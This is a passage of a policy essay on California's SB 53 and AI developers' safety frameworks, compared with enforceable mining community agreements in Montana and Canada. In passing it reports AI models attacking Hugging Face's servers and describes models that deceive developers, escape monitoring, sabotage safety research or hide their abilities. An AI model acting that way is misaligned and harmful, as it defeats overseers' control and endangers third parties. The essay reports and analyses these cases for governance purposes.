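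The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The table lists some of them and the separate rules on releases and revisions.

| Subject | What the law requires | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | A description of how the company defines and assesses them | Where they lie |
| Safeguards | A description of how it applies them after an assessment | Which ones, and how well they must work |
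| Outside assessment | A description of how it uses third parties | Who they are and what they see |
| Use inside the company | A description of how it manages the risks, including models that get round oversight | Which uses need approval |
| Release of a new model | A report, no later than the release, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the role of outsiders | How much risk is acceptable |
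| Revisions | A review at least once a year, and a published justification for any material change | What to change, and what counts as a good reason |

One developer could set its biological threshold at a model that helps a novice, and another at a model that helps only an expert. Both would comply as long as they described how they chose the threshold and followed what they wrote.

SB 53 still adds something by listing subjects that a framework must cover. Some published frameworks had no capability thresholds, and a company covered by the law must now explain how it defines them. It must also address its internal use of models, which several of the 2026 incidents showed to be dangerous. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The public can't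 obtain these summaries through a records request, so officials may learn of a danger that other outsiders can't see.

### Thirty days to explain a change

A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need to get approval or give advance notice. Read literally, the rule would let a company loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new terms on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March.

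The rule would still have helped with some earlier revisions. In 2025, xAI apparently replaced a commitment to outside testing without explaining the change publicly. A company that did this now would have to give the public a reason if the change was "material", a word the law does not define.

But SB 53 does not require companies to list their changes. A company could justify a new version in general terms and leave readers to find each commitment it loosened, as they had to with OpenAI's 2025 revision.

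### A million dollars per violation

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

This is a small sum for a frontier developer. Anthropic had revenue of $35 billion in the year to September 2026, or about $1 million every 15 minutes, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The law doesn't specify whether a months-long breach counts as one violation or many, so the total could be much higher. But if delaying a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a penalty of this size won't by itself make the delay worthwhile, though the lawsuit and the publicity may matter more than the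 money.

SB 53 also makes breaches easier to discover. Employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents may report violations, such as skipping a promised test, to the attorney general, who has the power to act. The company may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. These protections don't cover other staff who might know of a breach, though other California law protects employees more generally.

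### Does a penalty make promises vaguer?

Suppose a developer plans to have outside testers attack its filters for 200 hours before each release. It can put that number in its framework or write only that it uses outside testers "where appropriate". If it then releases a model after 150 hours of testing, only the precise wording clearly exposes it to a penalty. Its lawyers would therefore prefer the vaguer wording, even though the company might do the same testing under either.

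Companies still have reasons to be precise, since customers and staff may want specific promises and an empty framework invites criticism. But these pressures are less direct than a lawyer asking what happens if the company can't keep a particular commitment.

Much of the vagueness in companies' frameworks was there before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't have caused most of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, before the law took effect, found that every developer scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. SB 53 does, however, give companies a new reason to keep their frameworks vague.

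The same incentive may help explain why OpenAI announced its new 2026 precautions in blog posts and apparently did not add them to the Preparedness Framework. Adding them would have given the attorney general more terms to enforce. OpenAI has not given this as its reason, and rewriting the framework in a rush after an incident might also have produced a poor framework.

### Anthropic's two documents

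Anthropic dealt with the problem by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for regulators, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
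|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To comply with SB 53 and other regulation | To set out what Anthropic considers best practice |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; sabotage in high-stakes settings |
| If Anthropic breaks it | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No penalty under SB 53 for the breach itself |
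| If Anthropic changes it | A published justification within 30 days for a material change | Board approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The compliance framework is broader in some areas, since it includes cyberattacks as a main category. Both documents describe how Anthropic assesses and protects its models. The main dispute is how firmly the compliance framework binds the company.

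Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, called it a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment, in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduced. Even if he is right about the text, Anthropic may still have complied with SB 53, because the law requires a developer to describe how it approaches the risks of internal use, and a company can describe an approach without promising a particular result.

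Anthropic said the voluntary policy reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. Amodei later replied to Calvin and, according to thezvi's summary, defended both the separate framework and the 2026 changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy as necessary for flexibility.

Keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its SB 53 framework does let Anthropic experiment in the policy without legal risk. If every sentence of the policy carried a possible penalty, Anthropic would have a reason to delete the most ambitious ones. But SB 53 was already flexible, because a company can revise its framework whenever it likes if it publishes a justification. The separate framework adds protection from penalties when Anthropic's conduct falls short of the policy.

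The separation mattered within two months, when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026. The commitment was in the voluntary document, so SB 53's rule on revisions did not apply, though Anthropic published its reasons anyway. Anthropic had written the previous December that the law would ensure companies couldn't abandon their transparency practices "quietly". That was accurate, but the law still lets a company abandon a commitment openly.

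SB 53 still partly covers the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whether or not they concern the compliance framework. If Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy, the attorney general could probably pursue the false claim, but not the breach itself. The law exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

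### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release lacked safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

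OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

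The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked the ability to complete tasks autonomously, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for doing so. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Calvin said the rule's wording did not look ambiguous to him.

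The timing supports the critics, because OpenAI published its narrower reading alongside the model that needed it, when a company has the most to gain from such a reading. But a company might discover a real ambiguity only when it first applies a rule, and this was the first model to reach High for cyberattacks.

A court would have to decide whether OpenAI was interpreting its framework or changing it. SB 53 requires a company to publish a revised framework and a justification only if it makes a material change. The law's good-faith exemption would not settle the question, because it covers misleading statements and not the duty to comply with the framework.

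The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has apparently announced no finding since. Developers therefore don't know whether ambiguity is a defence. If it is, a company benefits from vague wording both when it decides what to do and when someone accuses it of a breach.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 asks so little.

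### The attack that SB 53 missed

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the narrower law a mistake.

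An AI system could break into another company's servers without meeting any of the definitions. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

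California's November lawsuit against OpenAI instead relies on older, broader laws on nuisance and unfair business practices. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state does not need to show that OpenAI's own framework forbade this. If it wins, a court could impose standards that OpenAI never chose.

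A weakness of general laws is that a developer may not learn what counts as an unfair practice in AI testing until a judge decides, perhaps years after the event, whereas it can look up what its own framework requires.

### Outside checks in Europe and New York

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more authority over developers. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

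Companies can sign a code of practice as one way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to decide in advance what level of risk they would accept and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. They still write their own frameworks, but they must show them to a regulator that can object. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $35 billion in revenue, that is about $1 billion, roughly a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

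New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. But it requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers.

### Liability for false reassurance

Federal officials have also turned to general law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicted that the inquiry would compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. A government task force, which has FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as one of its vice chairs, is also considering how existing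 liability laws could apply to AI companies.

An investigation into whether a company deceived its customers does not establish wrongdoing, but it could cover promises that fall outside SB 53's duty to comply, because a company can deceive customers about voluntary policies as easily as mandatory ones. Moving a promise out of a compliance document would therefore not protect a company that advertised the promise and secretly ignored it.

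Anthropic's prospectus gives some idea of how a company writes when investors might sue over what it tells them. Nearly a third of the 335-page document, filed on 26 October 2026, described risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which abilities to restrict, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported.

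Long lists of risks are normal in such filings, so these warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. They do show that liability can affect warnings and promises differently. A company that fears being sued for misleading investors has a reason to disclose dangers, and Anthropic declared in the November version of the prospectus that its AI research threshold had been met. The same fear gives a company a reason to promise little. thezvi interpreted the October filing to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

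### What the companies asked for

By autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for more legislation. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 53, but after its models attacked Hugging Face, it wanted the state to toughen the law, Constantin (2026) reported on 24 August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules.

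Anthropic had supported SB 53 since September 2025, and Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In December 2025, its federal proposal called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" for transparency that did not lock in particular technical methods. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was proposing that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to an agency with authority to act on the results. That month, Amodei also argued that the government should be able to block a model's release.

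This would be much closer to a legal minimum, because an agency could decide that a company's safeguards were not good enough even if the company had followed its own framework.

Both companies have a commercial reason to want such rules, since a law would impose on their rivals some of the costs they say they already bear. Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for regulation that gives them an anti-competitive "moat". The companies' commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of their proposals, such as which companies the rules would cover. It doesn't show that a minimum is unnecessary, and self-interested proposals could still improve safety.

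Anthropic drew criticism over the details in October, when a draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked. Calvin objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and that its wording seemed intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. He acknowledged that it contained good provisions, but thought it required the federal government to meet an extremely high standard before blocking a model. thezvi found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

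Their objection depends on whether a federal law would bar stricter state rules. If it only sets a minimum, California can still demand more. A law that bars stricter rules would give developers a single national standard, which is cheaper to follow than fifty different ones, but the public would then depend on a federal agency being willing and able to act. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping AI legislation, so critics had reason to doubt that it would block a release, especially when that power is difficult to use.

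SB 53 allows California to let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A federal bill could treat safety frameworks the same way, so that companies avoid duplicate paperwork and states keep their stricter protections.

According to thezvi, Amodei agreed in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better, and he took responsibility. But he stood by the company's overall record, pointing out that it had supported AI regulation when doing so was politically risky.

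In September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately. But Bonta had also opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave California with less power to enforce companies' promises than it has now.

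## Mining companies and the communities that bargain with them

Under SB 53, California can penalise an AI company for breaking its own safety framework, but the company can still rewrite the framework without anyone else's consent. Some mining companies have given up that freedom by signing contracts with people who live near their mines.

A community agreement, also called an impact and benefit agreement, is a contract that a resource company negotiates with the people living near its project. An Indigenous organisation, a residents' group or a local government may sign for the community. The community typically supports the project, or at least agrees not to oppose it. In return, the company offers some mix of money, jobs, environmental limits and a role in monitoring.

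According to Reuters Events, the benefits to communities generally include projects such as schools and health facilities, and increasingly a share of revenue. Davy, of the mining industry association ICMM, argued there that most Indigenous communities object only to mining that doesn't benefit them. That is an industry view, and some communities would rather have no mine.

The company and the community usually try to settle disputes themselves, sometimes with a mediator. If they fail, the contract may provide for arbitration or a court case.

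A mining company often has no legal duty to sign an agreement with a community, so the agreement begins as a voluntary commitment. Once the company signs, the community can enforce the agreement, and the company can't change it alone.

### A lawsuit to trade

Stillwater Mining Company produces palladium and platinum in southern Montana. Its first mine, near Nye, began operating in the 1980s. In the 1990s the company wanted to expand that mine and open another near the East Boulder River. Northern Plains Resource Council, a group founded by ranchers, farmers and conservationists, challenged the plans together with two local affiliates.

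In 1992 Northern Plains and one of its affiliates sued a state board for exempting the new mine from a key part of Montana's water quality law. In 1995, while the case was pending, the legislature weakened the standards the lawsuit relied on, according to Northern Plains Resource Council's *The Story of the Good Neighbor Agreement*. The case ended that year without a victory, and the groups would have had to start over.

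The groups sued again in February 1999, this time to overturn the state's approval of the expansion at Nye, but by May they were negotiating with Stillwater. According to the World Resources Institute's *Community Benefits Snapshot*, the groups expected litigation to be expensive and slow, while Stillwater's chief executive, Bill Nettles, wanted to avoid delays and improve the company's reputation in Montana. Other mining companies and trade associations pressed Stillwater not to sign, presumably because they feared their own neighbours would ask for the same terms.

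The talks lasted almost a year. Northern Plains estimates that it spent at least 3,000 hours of staff time and $63,000 on outside experts, which few communities could afford.

Stillwater Mining Company and Northern Plains Resource Council signed the *Good Neighbor Agreement* on 8 May 2000. The community groups permanently dropped their lawsuit. The company accepted stricter water limits than the law required, agreed to run buses for its workers, and promised not to build waste ponds within sight of the valley below the national forest. It also had to place permanent limits on developing some of its land.

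The contract lets the groups sue over new permits, although Northern Plains describes them as having given up that option. If they sue, the company can suspend the parts of the agreement that relate to the permit, and those parts end if the case is still unresolved after a suspension of at least 18 months. The groups can challenge further waste ponds at one ranch without this risk. They also kept the right to comment on permits and to sue the company for breaking the contract.

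Some environmentalists had doubts. Whitney (2001) quoted Aimee Boulanger of the Mineral Policy Center, one of the industry's fiercest critics, who said she would praise the company only once it ran a clean mine. But she found the agreement exciting because she considered existing regulation "woefully inadequate".

Even if the regulation was weak, it set a legal minimum. The company needed permits, and the groups could challenge them in court. Stillwater therefore shows that people with legal rights can trade them for terms the law doesn't require, not that private promises tighten when there is no law.

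### Two votes against two

The agreement aims to keep the rivers and groundwater at baseline quality, roughly their condition before mining. It does this through trigger levels, which resemble the capability thresholds in AI safety frameworks. Each kind of trigger normally has three tiers, with stronger responses at higher tiers.

If nitrogen in a river near the mine rises above the second tier, an independent expert investigates and recommends measures, such as better water treatment. Once an oversight committee approves them, the company must start work immediately, at a cost of up to $500,000 a year. The committee also sets a date by which the nitrogen should be back below the trigger.

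Company staff and consultants collect most of the samples, but the community groups can watch, take duplicates and do their own sampling on the company's land. Few outsiders can run comparable tests on an unreleased AI model.

Each mine has its own oversight committee, with two members from the company and two from the groups. Decisions require a majority, so neither side can outvote the other. If the committee has not reached a majority 120 days after an issue first appears in its minutes, either side can take the dispute to arbitration within the next 30 days. The company and the groups each choose one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. The panel has 180 days from the written demand to issue its award, so a dispute could take about 11 months to resolve.

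The panel's awards also bind the company only up to a financial limit, which is $1 million a year for awards about new technologies or practices and $100,000 a year for each mine for awards about water monitoring. If an award exceeds the limit, the groups may present their case to the company's board, which can refuse to pay the rest. For duties that leave the company no discretion, such as a deadline, the groups can ask a court to order the company to comply.

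### The company pays its critics' experts

The groups could hardly have used these rights without money for scientists. The company originally reimbursed their costs up to $135,000 a year, a limit that rises with inflation. By 2024 the approved budget for running the agreement and hiring technical experts had grown to about $523,000, according to the World Resources Institute. The Climate and Community Institute's *Enduring mining oversight and mitigation through a focused Good Neighbor Agreement* attributes the growth to the cost of outside engineers.

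Critics who depend on a company's money may criticize it less harshly. The contract reduces this danger by letting the groups choose their own consultants and the manager of the account used to pay them. But the two sides must agree on a new budget every year, so the company keeps some influence.

When a study calls for a neutral expert, the company and the groups choose one together. If they can't agree, each side nominates three candidates and may strike up to two of the other side's. They then draw one of the remaining names at random. The expert must disclose any financial ties to either side and owes professional duties to both. The White House Accord has no comparable rules for its auditors.

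The contract also limits what the company can keep secret. The company may withhold trade secrets and sensitive business information from the public, but it must show them to the groups' designated representatives and justify each claim of confidentiality in writing. If the groups dispute a claim, either side can ask a court to decide. METR can object publicly when Anthropic redacts one of its reports, but it has no comparable judge to appeal to.

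The groups accept restrictions too. If they leak confidential information, they must pay a fine ranging from $1,000 for a first violation to $10,000 for a deliberate one. If the company breaks the agreement and promptly fixes the problem, the groups must wait 60 days before telling the public. The waiting period doesn't apply to repeated failures or violations of environmental law. The delay gives the company a reason to fix problems quickly, but neighbours outside the groups may learn of them late.

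### Seven amendments

The company can change the contract only with the groups' written agreement. The contract's cover lists seven amendments since 2000, most of which added to the company's obligations.

| Date | Main change | Effect on the company's obligations |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Replaces two ranches on the list of land to protect from development with two other properties | Mixed |
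| August 2005 | Updates the text for completed projects and adds a commitment on water treatment | Mostly tighter |
| November 2009 | Revises the plans for traffic and mine waste | Unclear |
| May 2014 | Adds groundwater monitoring and a response plan at East Boulder | Tighter |
| December 2014 | Adds a plan to reduce the effects of the Blitz and Benbow projects | Tighter |
| October 2016 | Gives the groups a defined role in planning larger waste sites | Tighter |
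| October 2023 | Replaces the groundwater plans with broader water plans for both mines | Tighter |

Before the 2005 amendment, the company was removing more than 90 percent of pollutants from the waste water that it discharged into the ground. By the parties' account, this was about ten times better than the law required. The amendment committed the company to maintaining that performance as an annual average, with some allowance for unusual circumstances.

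Rising nitrogen levels led to the water amendments of 2014 and 2023. Zuzulock told a state working group that the original modelling and permits had not predicted some of the mines' effects on water (*Good Neighbor Agreement Water Resources Adaptive Management Plan Development and Implementation*, 2022). Nitrogen had exceeded the agreement's triggers in groundwater and surface water. Zuzulock is one of the groups' designated consultants, so she is not a neutral judge, but the company signed an amendment that gives the same reason for the change.

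The agreement failed to prevent this pollution, even though one of its main aims was to maintain baseline water quality. But its triggers revealed a problem that had gone undetected under the permits, and both sides then had to respond. In 2015 the company lined its waste rock piles to keep nitrogen out of the river.

The committees approved the new water plans in 2020, but the parties did not sign the amendment incorporating them until October 2023. Compared with that delay, OpenAI's failure to revise its framework within four months of promising to do so looks less damning.

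The committees must review the Stillwater water plans every three years, but if they can't agree on a change, the latest approved plan remains enforceable. Delay and disagreement therefore can't loosen the company's obligations. An AI developer, by contrast, can loosen its framework with only the approval of its own governing bodies.

### New owners and a fall in prices

The contract binds any company that takes over the mines. Stillwater had to file a summary of it with the county land records so that a buyer would know about it. The agreement remained in force after the Russian company Norilsk Nickel bought 51 percent of Stillwater in 2003 and after the South African company now called Sibanye-Stillwater took over in 2017.

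The World Resources Institute attributed this largely to managers who stayed at the mines when the owners changed, including two senior members of the environmental team. New employees also learn about the agreement when they join. In daily work, the contract may have mattered less than the people who were used to following it, but a hostile owner would still have had to go through its procedures to get out of it.

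The company also still benefits. In Yellowstone Public Radio's *Good Neighbor Agreement reaches 25 years* (2025), Heather McDowell of Sibanye-Stillwater said that permitting is simpler because the company settles objections with the groups before it applies to the agencies.

In September 2024 the company announced it would cut production and lay off hundreds of workers because the price of palladium had fallen. The World Resources Institute expected the agreement to survive, since low prices don't release the company from its obligations. The citizen groups were still meeting regularly with the company in May 2025. A longer slump might test the agreement harder, especially if the company had to choose between water treatment and jobs.

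In the agreement's first 24 years, the parties never went to arbitration and had no environmental lawsuits. This suggests that they settled their disagreements well. But the groups also had a strong reason not to sue over permits, because they could have lost much of the agreement if they did. The Climate and Community Institute reports a continuing debate over the money needed to close the mines properly, and some residents think the agreement holds back the local economy.

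The groups never claimed to represent everyone in the area, and only those who signed the contract can enforce it. Their committee members are volunteers who spend an average of 10 to 20 hours a week on the work. If nobody replaced these volunteers, the agreement could weaken without any change to its text.

### A watchdog for a diamond mine

At Ekati, a diamond mine in Canada's Northwest Territories, governments signed the main contract and an independent organisation does the monitoring. A federal panel began reviewing the proposed mine in December 1994 and recommended its approval in June 1996. On 6 January 1997 the mining company BHP signed an agreement with the federal and territorial governments. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency's *Environmental Agreement Negotiation Record, Ekati Diamond Mine* (1997) describes the agreement as legally binding and covering environmental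 management, monitoring, reporting and closure.

The parties wanted to address environmental concerns that existing law did not cover. For instance, no statute specifically required a closure plan or money set aside to pay for one, although the mine's water licences did. The agreement provides for both and has its own procedure for resolving disputes.

Four Indigenous organisations signed a separate protocol with BHP and both governments on how to set up the monitoring agency. Their communities, whose traditional lands the mine would affect, wanted an impartial, knowledgeable third party to watch how the company managed the environment. The Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency began work as a nonprofit in February 1997 and calls itself a public watchdog.

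In Montana, citizens sit on the committees and vote, and experts advise them. At Ekati, the communities have a permanent organisation to follow the technical work, and this arrangement should depend less on volunteers. But the communities did not sign the main environmental agreement, so they may have to rely more on the governments to enforce it.

The parties have changed the Ekati agreement three times, in 2003, 2013 and 2018 (Independent Environmental Monitoring Agency, *Consolidated Environmental Agreement for the Ekati Diamond Project*, 2019). The 2013 change, made the year BHP sold the mine to Dominion Diamond, was an assumption agreement, a contract in which a new party takes on existing obligations. In July 2020, Dominion sent its annual environmental summary to the governments, the monitoring agency and the regional water board (Dominion Diamond Mines, *Ekati Diamond Mine*, 2020).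 Another annual report, *Ekati Diamond Mine* (2025), went to the same recipients in October 2025.

The duty to report has therefore lasted more than 28 years and continued after a sale. But reporting is among the easier duties to keep. These reports are good evidence that the agreement still operates, but weaker evidence that it protects the land and water well.

Canadian officials have sometimes gone further and made a community agreement compulsory. Giant Mine, an old gold mine near Yellowknife, needed a large clean-up. In 2014 ministers required those responsible to negotiate a binding environmental agreement, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Giant Mine Remediation Project Environmental Agreement*. The negotiations had to include at least the Yellowknives Dene First Nation, the city and the local organisation Alternatives North, and the agreement had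 to establish an independent oversight body.

This approach falls between a detailed legal minimum and a voluntary promise. The government doesn't have to write every rule, but whoever carries out the project can't write the rules alone, whereas AI developers largely can under SB 53.

### What happens if there is no deal

Stillwater is an unusually successful case. The World Resources Institute notes that people often call it the "Cadillac" of such agreements. In *Indigenous Participation in Environmental Management of Mining Projects*, O'Faircheallaigh and Corbett (2005) studied agreements between Aboriginal landowners and mining companies in Australia. They found that such agreements can give Aboriginal people a greater role in environmental management, but that most do not. They attributed this to the weak bargaining position of many Aboriginal peoples.

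A community's bargaining position depends heavily on what the company expects to happen if the talks fail. If the company expects a lawsuit that would delay an expansion by two years and cost it $40 million, it could offer concessions worth almost that much and still be better off. If it instead expects approval within six months, at a cost of $5 million, it has little reason to offer more than $5 million, even if the community's concerns are the same.

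Under Australia's Native Title Act 1993, many groups have a right to negotiate over a proposed mine but no right to refuse it. If the talks fail, a tribunal can let the project proceed. Traditional owners of Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory, however, can refuse consent to exploration.

The Australian results may have other explanations. A community may prefer payments or jobs to a seat on an environmental committee, particularly if it is poor. It may also lack the experts to use that seat. But weak bargaining power could also explain these choices, since a stronger community might have obtained both the money and the seat. Greater participation doesn't guarantee cleaner water either, so the study doesn't establish how well the agreements protect the environment.

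Researchers need to compare many agreements, because a famous success such as Stillwater shows little about the average one. A book by O'Faircheallaigh examines 45 negotiations across Australia's main mining regions, along with four detailed cases from Australia and Canada. Such work is difficult because companies and communities keep many agreements confidential. Published AI safety frameworks are easier to compare, since anyone can read them.

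The law gave communities leverage in each of the stronger cases. The groups in Montana could challenge a permit. At Ekati the company had to pass a federal review, and at Giant Mine ministers ordered the parties to negotiate. California's attorney general likewise had legal power over OpenAI's restructuring when he obtained safety terms from the company.

Communities can also lose such leverage, as the Montana groups did when the legislature weakened the water law in 1995. The groups may have been wise to turn their remaining rights into a contract, because a later change in the law would not automatically cancel it.

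### After the money is sunk

The economist Raymond Vernon's 1971 idea of the "obsolescing bargain" gives a reason to expect a company's obligations to its hosts to tighten over time. A government offers a foreign investor generous terms because the investor can still go elsewhere. Once the investor has built a mine, it can't take the mine away, so the government can demand more and the original bargain becomes obsolete.

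Suppose a mine costs $500 million to build and then earns $80 million a year above its running costs for ten years. Ignoring interest, the company earns back $800 million, for a profit of $300 million. Before construction, the government can therefore ask for at most $30 million a year without driving the company away. After construction, the company cannot recover the $500 million by closing the mine. It will keep mining as long as it keeps anything above its running costs, so the government could take almost the full $80 million a year.

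Vernon's argument applies best to governments, which can raise taxes or change the rules. A citizen group can't do either. Its main power is often to delay a permit, and it may lose that power once construction is complete. Bargaining power could then shift toward the company, the reverse of what Vernon described, because the company already has what it wanted from the community.

Stillwater's history partly fits Vernon's account. The company had already sunk money into one mine when the groups negotiated with it, and it couldn't move the ore. Its obligations have mostly tightened since. But it had to consent to every amendment, and the nitrogen readings gave both sides a practical reason to change the water rules.

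Stillwater's continuing need for permits probably mattered too. Its permit to discharge water at East Boulder comes up for renewal every five years, and in 2015 the company found it would need more space for mine waste. Each application gives the groups another chance to object and delay the permit, so they have kept their power over the company. A mine that got all its permits at the start might have treated its neighbours differently.

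The 2024 fall in palladium prices suggests a limit to the theory. If the surplus in the example fell from $80 million to $5 million a year, the government could take no more than $5 million a year without closing the mine. A closure would also hurt workers and local businesses, so a struggling company might persuade its neighbours to accept weaker terms.

The Ekati agreement adds little support for Vernon. It outlasted a change of owner, but that doesn't show it became stricter. The Australian results suggest that many communities start with too little power to benefit from the company's sunk costs, since even a company that can't move its mine has little to fear from neighbours who can't interrupt its work.

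### Why AI developers have no such neighbours

AI developers also sink money into a project before it earns anything. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can't recover the money by deciding not to release the model. But AI developers usually have no neighbouring community that can use this to demand better safeguards. The expense may make the company more eager to release the model, and so more likely to loosen a commitment that stands in the way.

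The table compares the Stillwater agreement with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Feature | Stillwater agreement | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can hold the company to it | Three citizen groups that signed the contract | No outside party to the policy |
| Trigger | Pollution above levels that both sides approved | Capability thresholds that Anthropic sets and assesses |
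| Required response | Measures to restore water quality, within spending limits | Anthropic's own list of measures; promises to delay depend on rivals |
| Outside checking | Experts whom the groups choose alone or with the company | Compulsory review of some Risk Reports; other evaluators under separate agreements |
| Changes | Written consent of the company and the groups | Board approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
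| If the company breaks it | Arbitration up to a financial limit, or a court order | No penalty under SB 53 for the breach itself |

An AI company could sign a similar contract with a nonprofit that campaigns on the public's behalf. It could agree not to change its safety framework without the nonprofit's consent, and let an arbitrator decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. But it would be difficult to give the company a reason to sign. Stillwater wanted to end a lawsuit and face fewer objections to its permits, and a nonprofit usually has no comparable right to give up in exchange.

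The public is also much harder to organise than the residents of two Montana valleys. An AI model might help someone attack a hospital on another continent, and the people at risk don't know in advance that they are. They have no contract with the developer and no veto over the release. Customers and evaluators do have contracts, but customers mostly bargain over the service they buy, and most evaluators depend on the company to invite them.

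A law could change this without prescribing every safeguard. If developers needed a permit to release their most capable models, and outsiders could challenge the permit, some developers might offer stricter terms in return for less opposition. The public would then have to worry about which groups got to negotiate and what they gave up, just as Montana residents who didn't sign the agreement might.

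Even a good contract would leave hard problems. The Stillwater agreement mostly requires monitoring, treatment and consultation, and both sides limited the cost in advance. It gives the groups no general right to stop the mines. The company's willingness to keep those promises is weak evidence that an AI developer would keep a promise to pause, which could cost it far more. Arbitration would also have to be faster, since an AI developer may revise its policy several times in the 11 months a Stillwater arbitration could take.

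AI companies also bargain with local communities when they build data centres. A data centre has a fixed site and usually needs local permission and a lot of electricity, and sometimes a lot of water, so a county or a residents' group may be able to delay it. The community can ask for payments, local jobs or limits on noise and water use in return for dropping its objections. It could in principle also ask the company not to weaken its safety framework, but it has little reason to, because its residents would gain only a tiny share of the worldwide benefit from safer models and would lose the whole project if the company walked away. Before construction, the company can also look for a county that asks for less.

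## Private standards in forestry and mine waste

A certification scheme can cover a whole industry, whereas a community agreement binds one company to its neighbours. Companies submit to audits against a private standard and may then market their products as compliant. If customers insist on the label, a company that ignores the standard loses sales, even if nobody near its forest or mine can take it to court.

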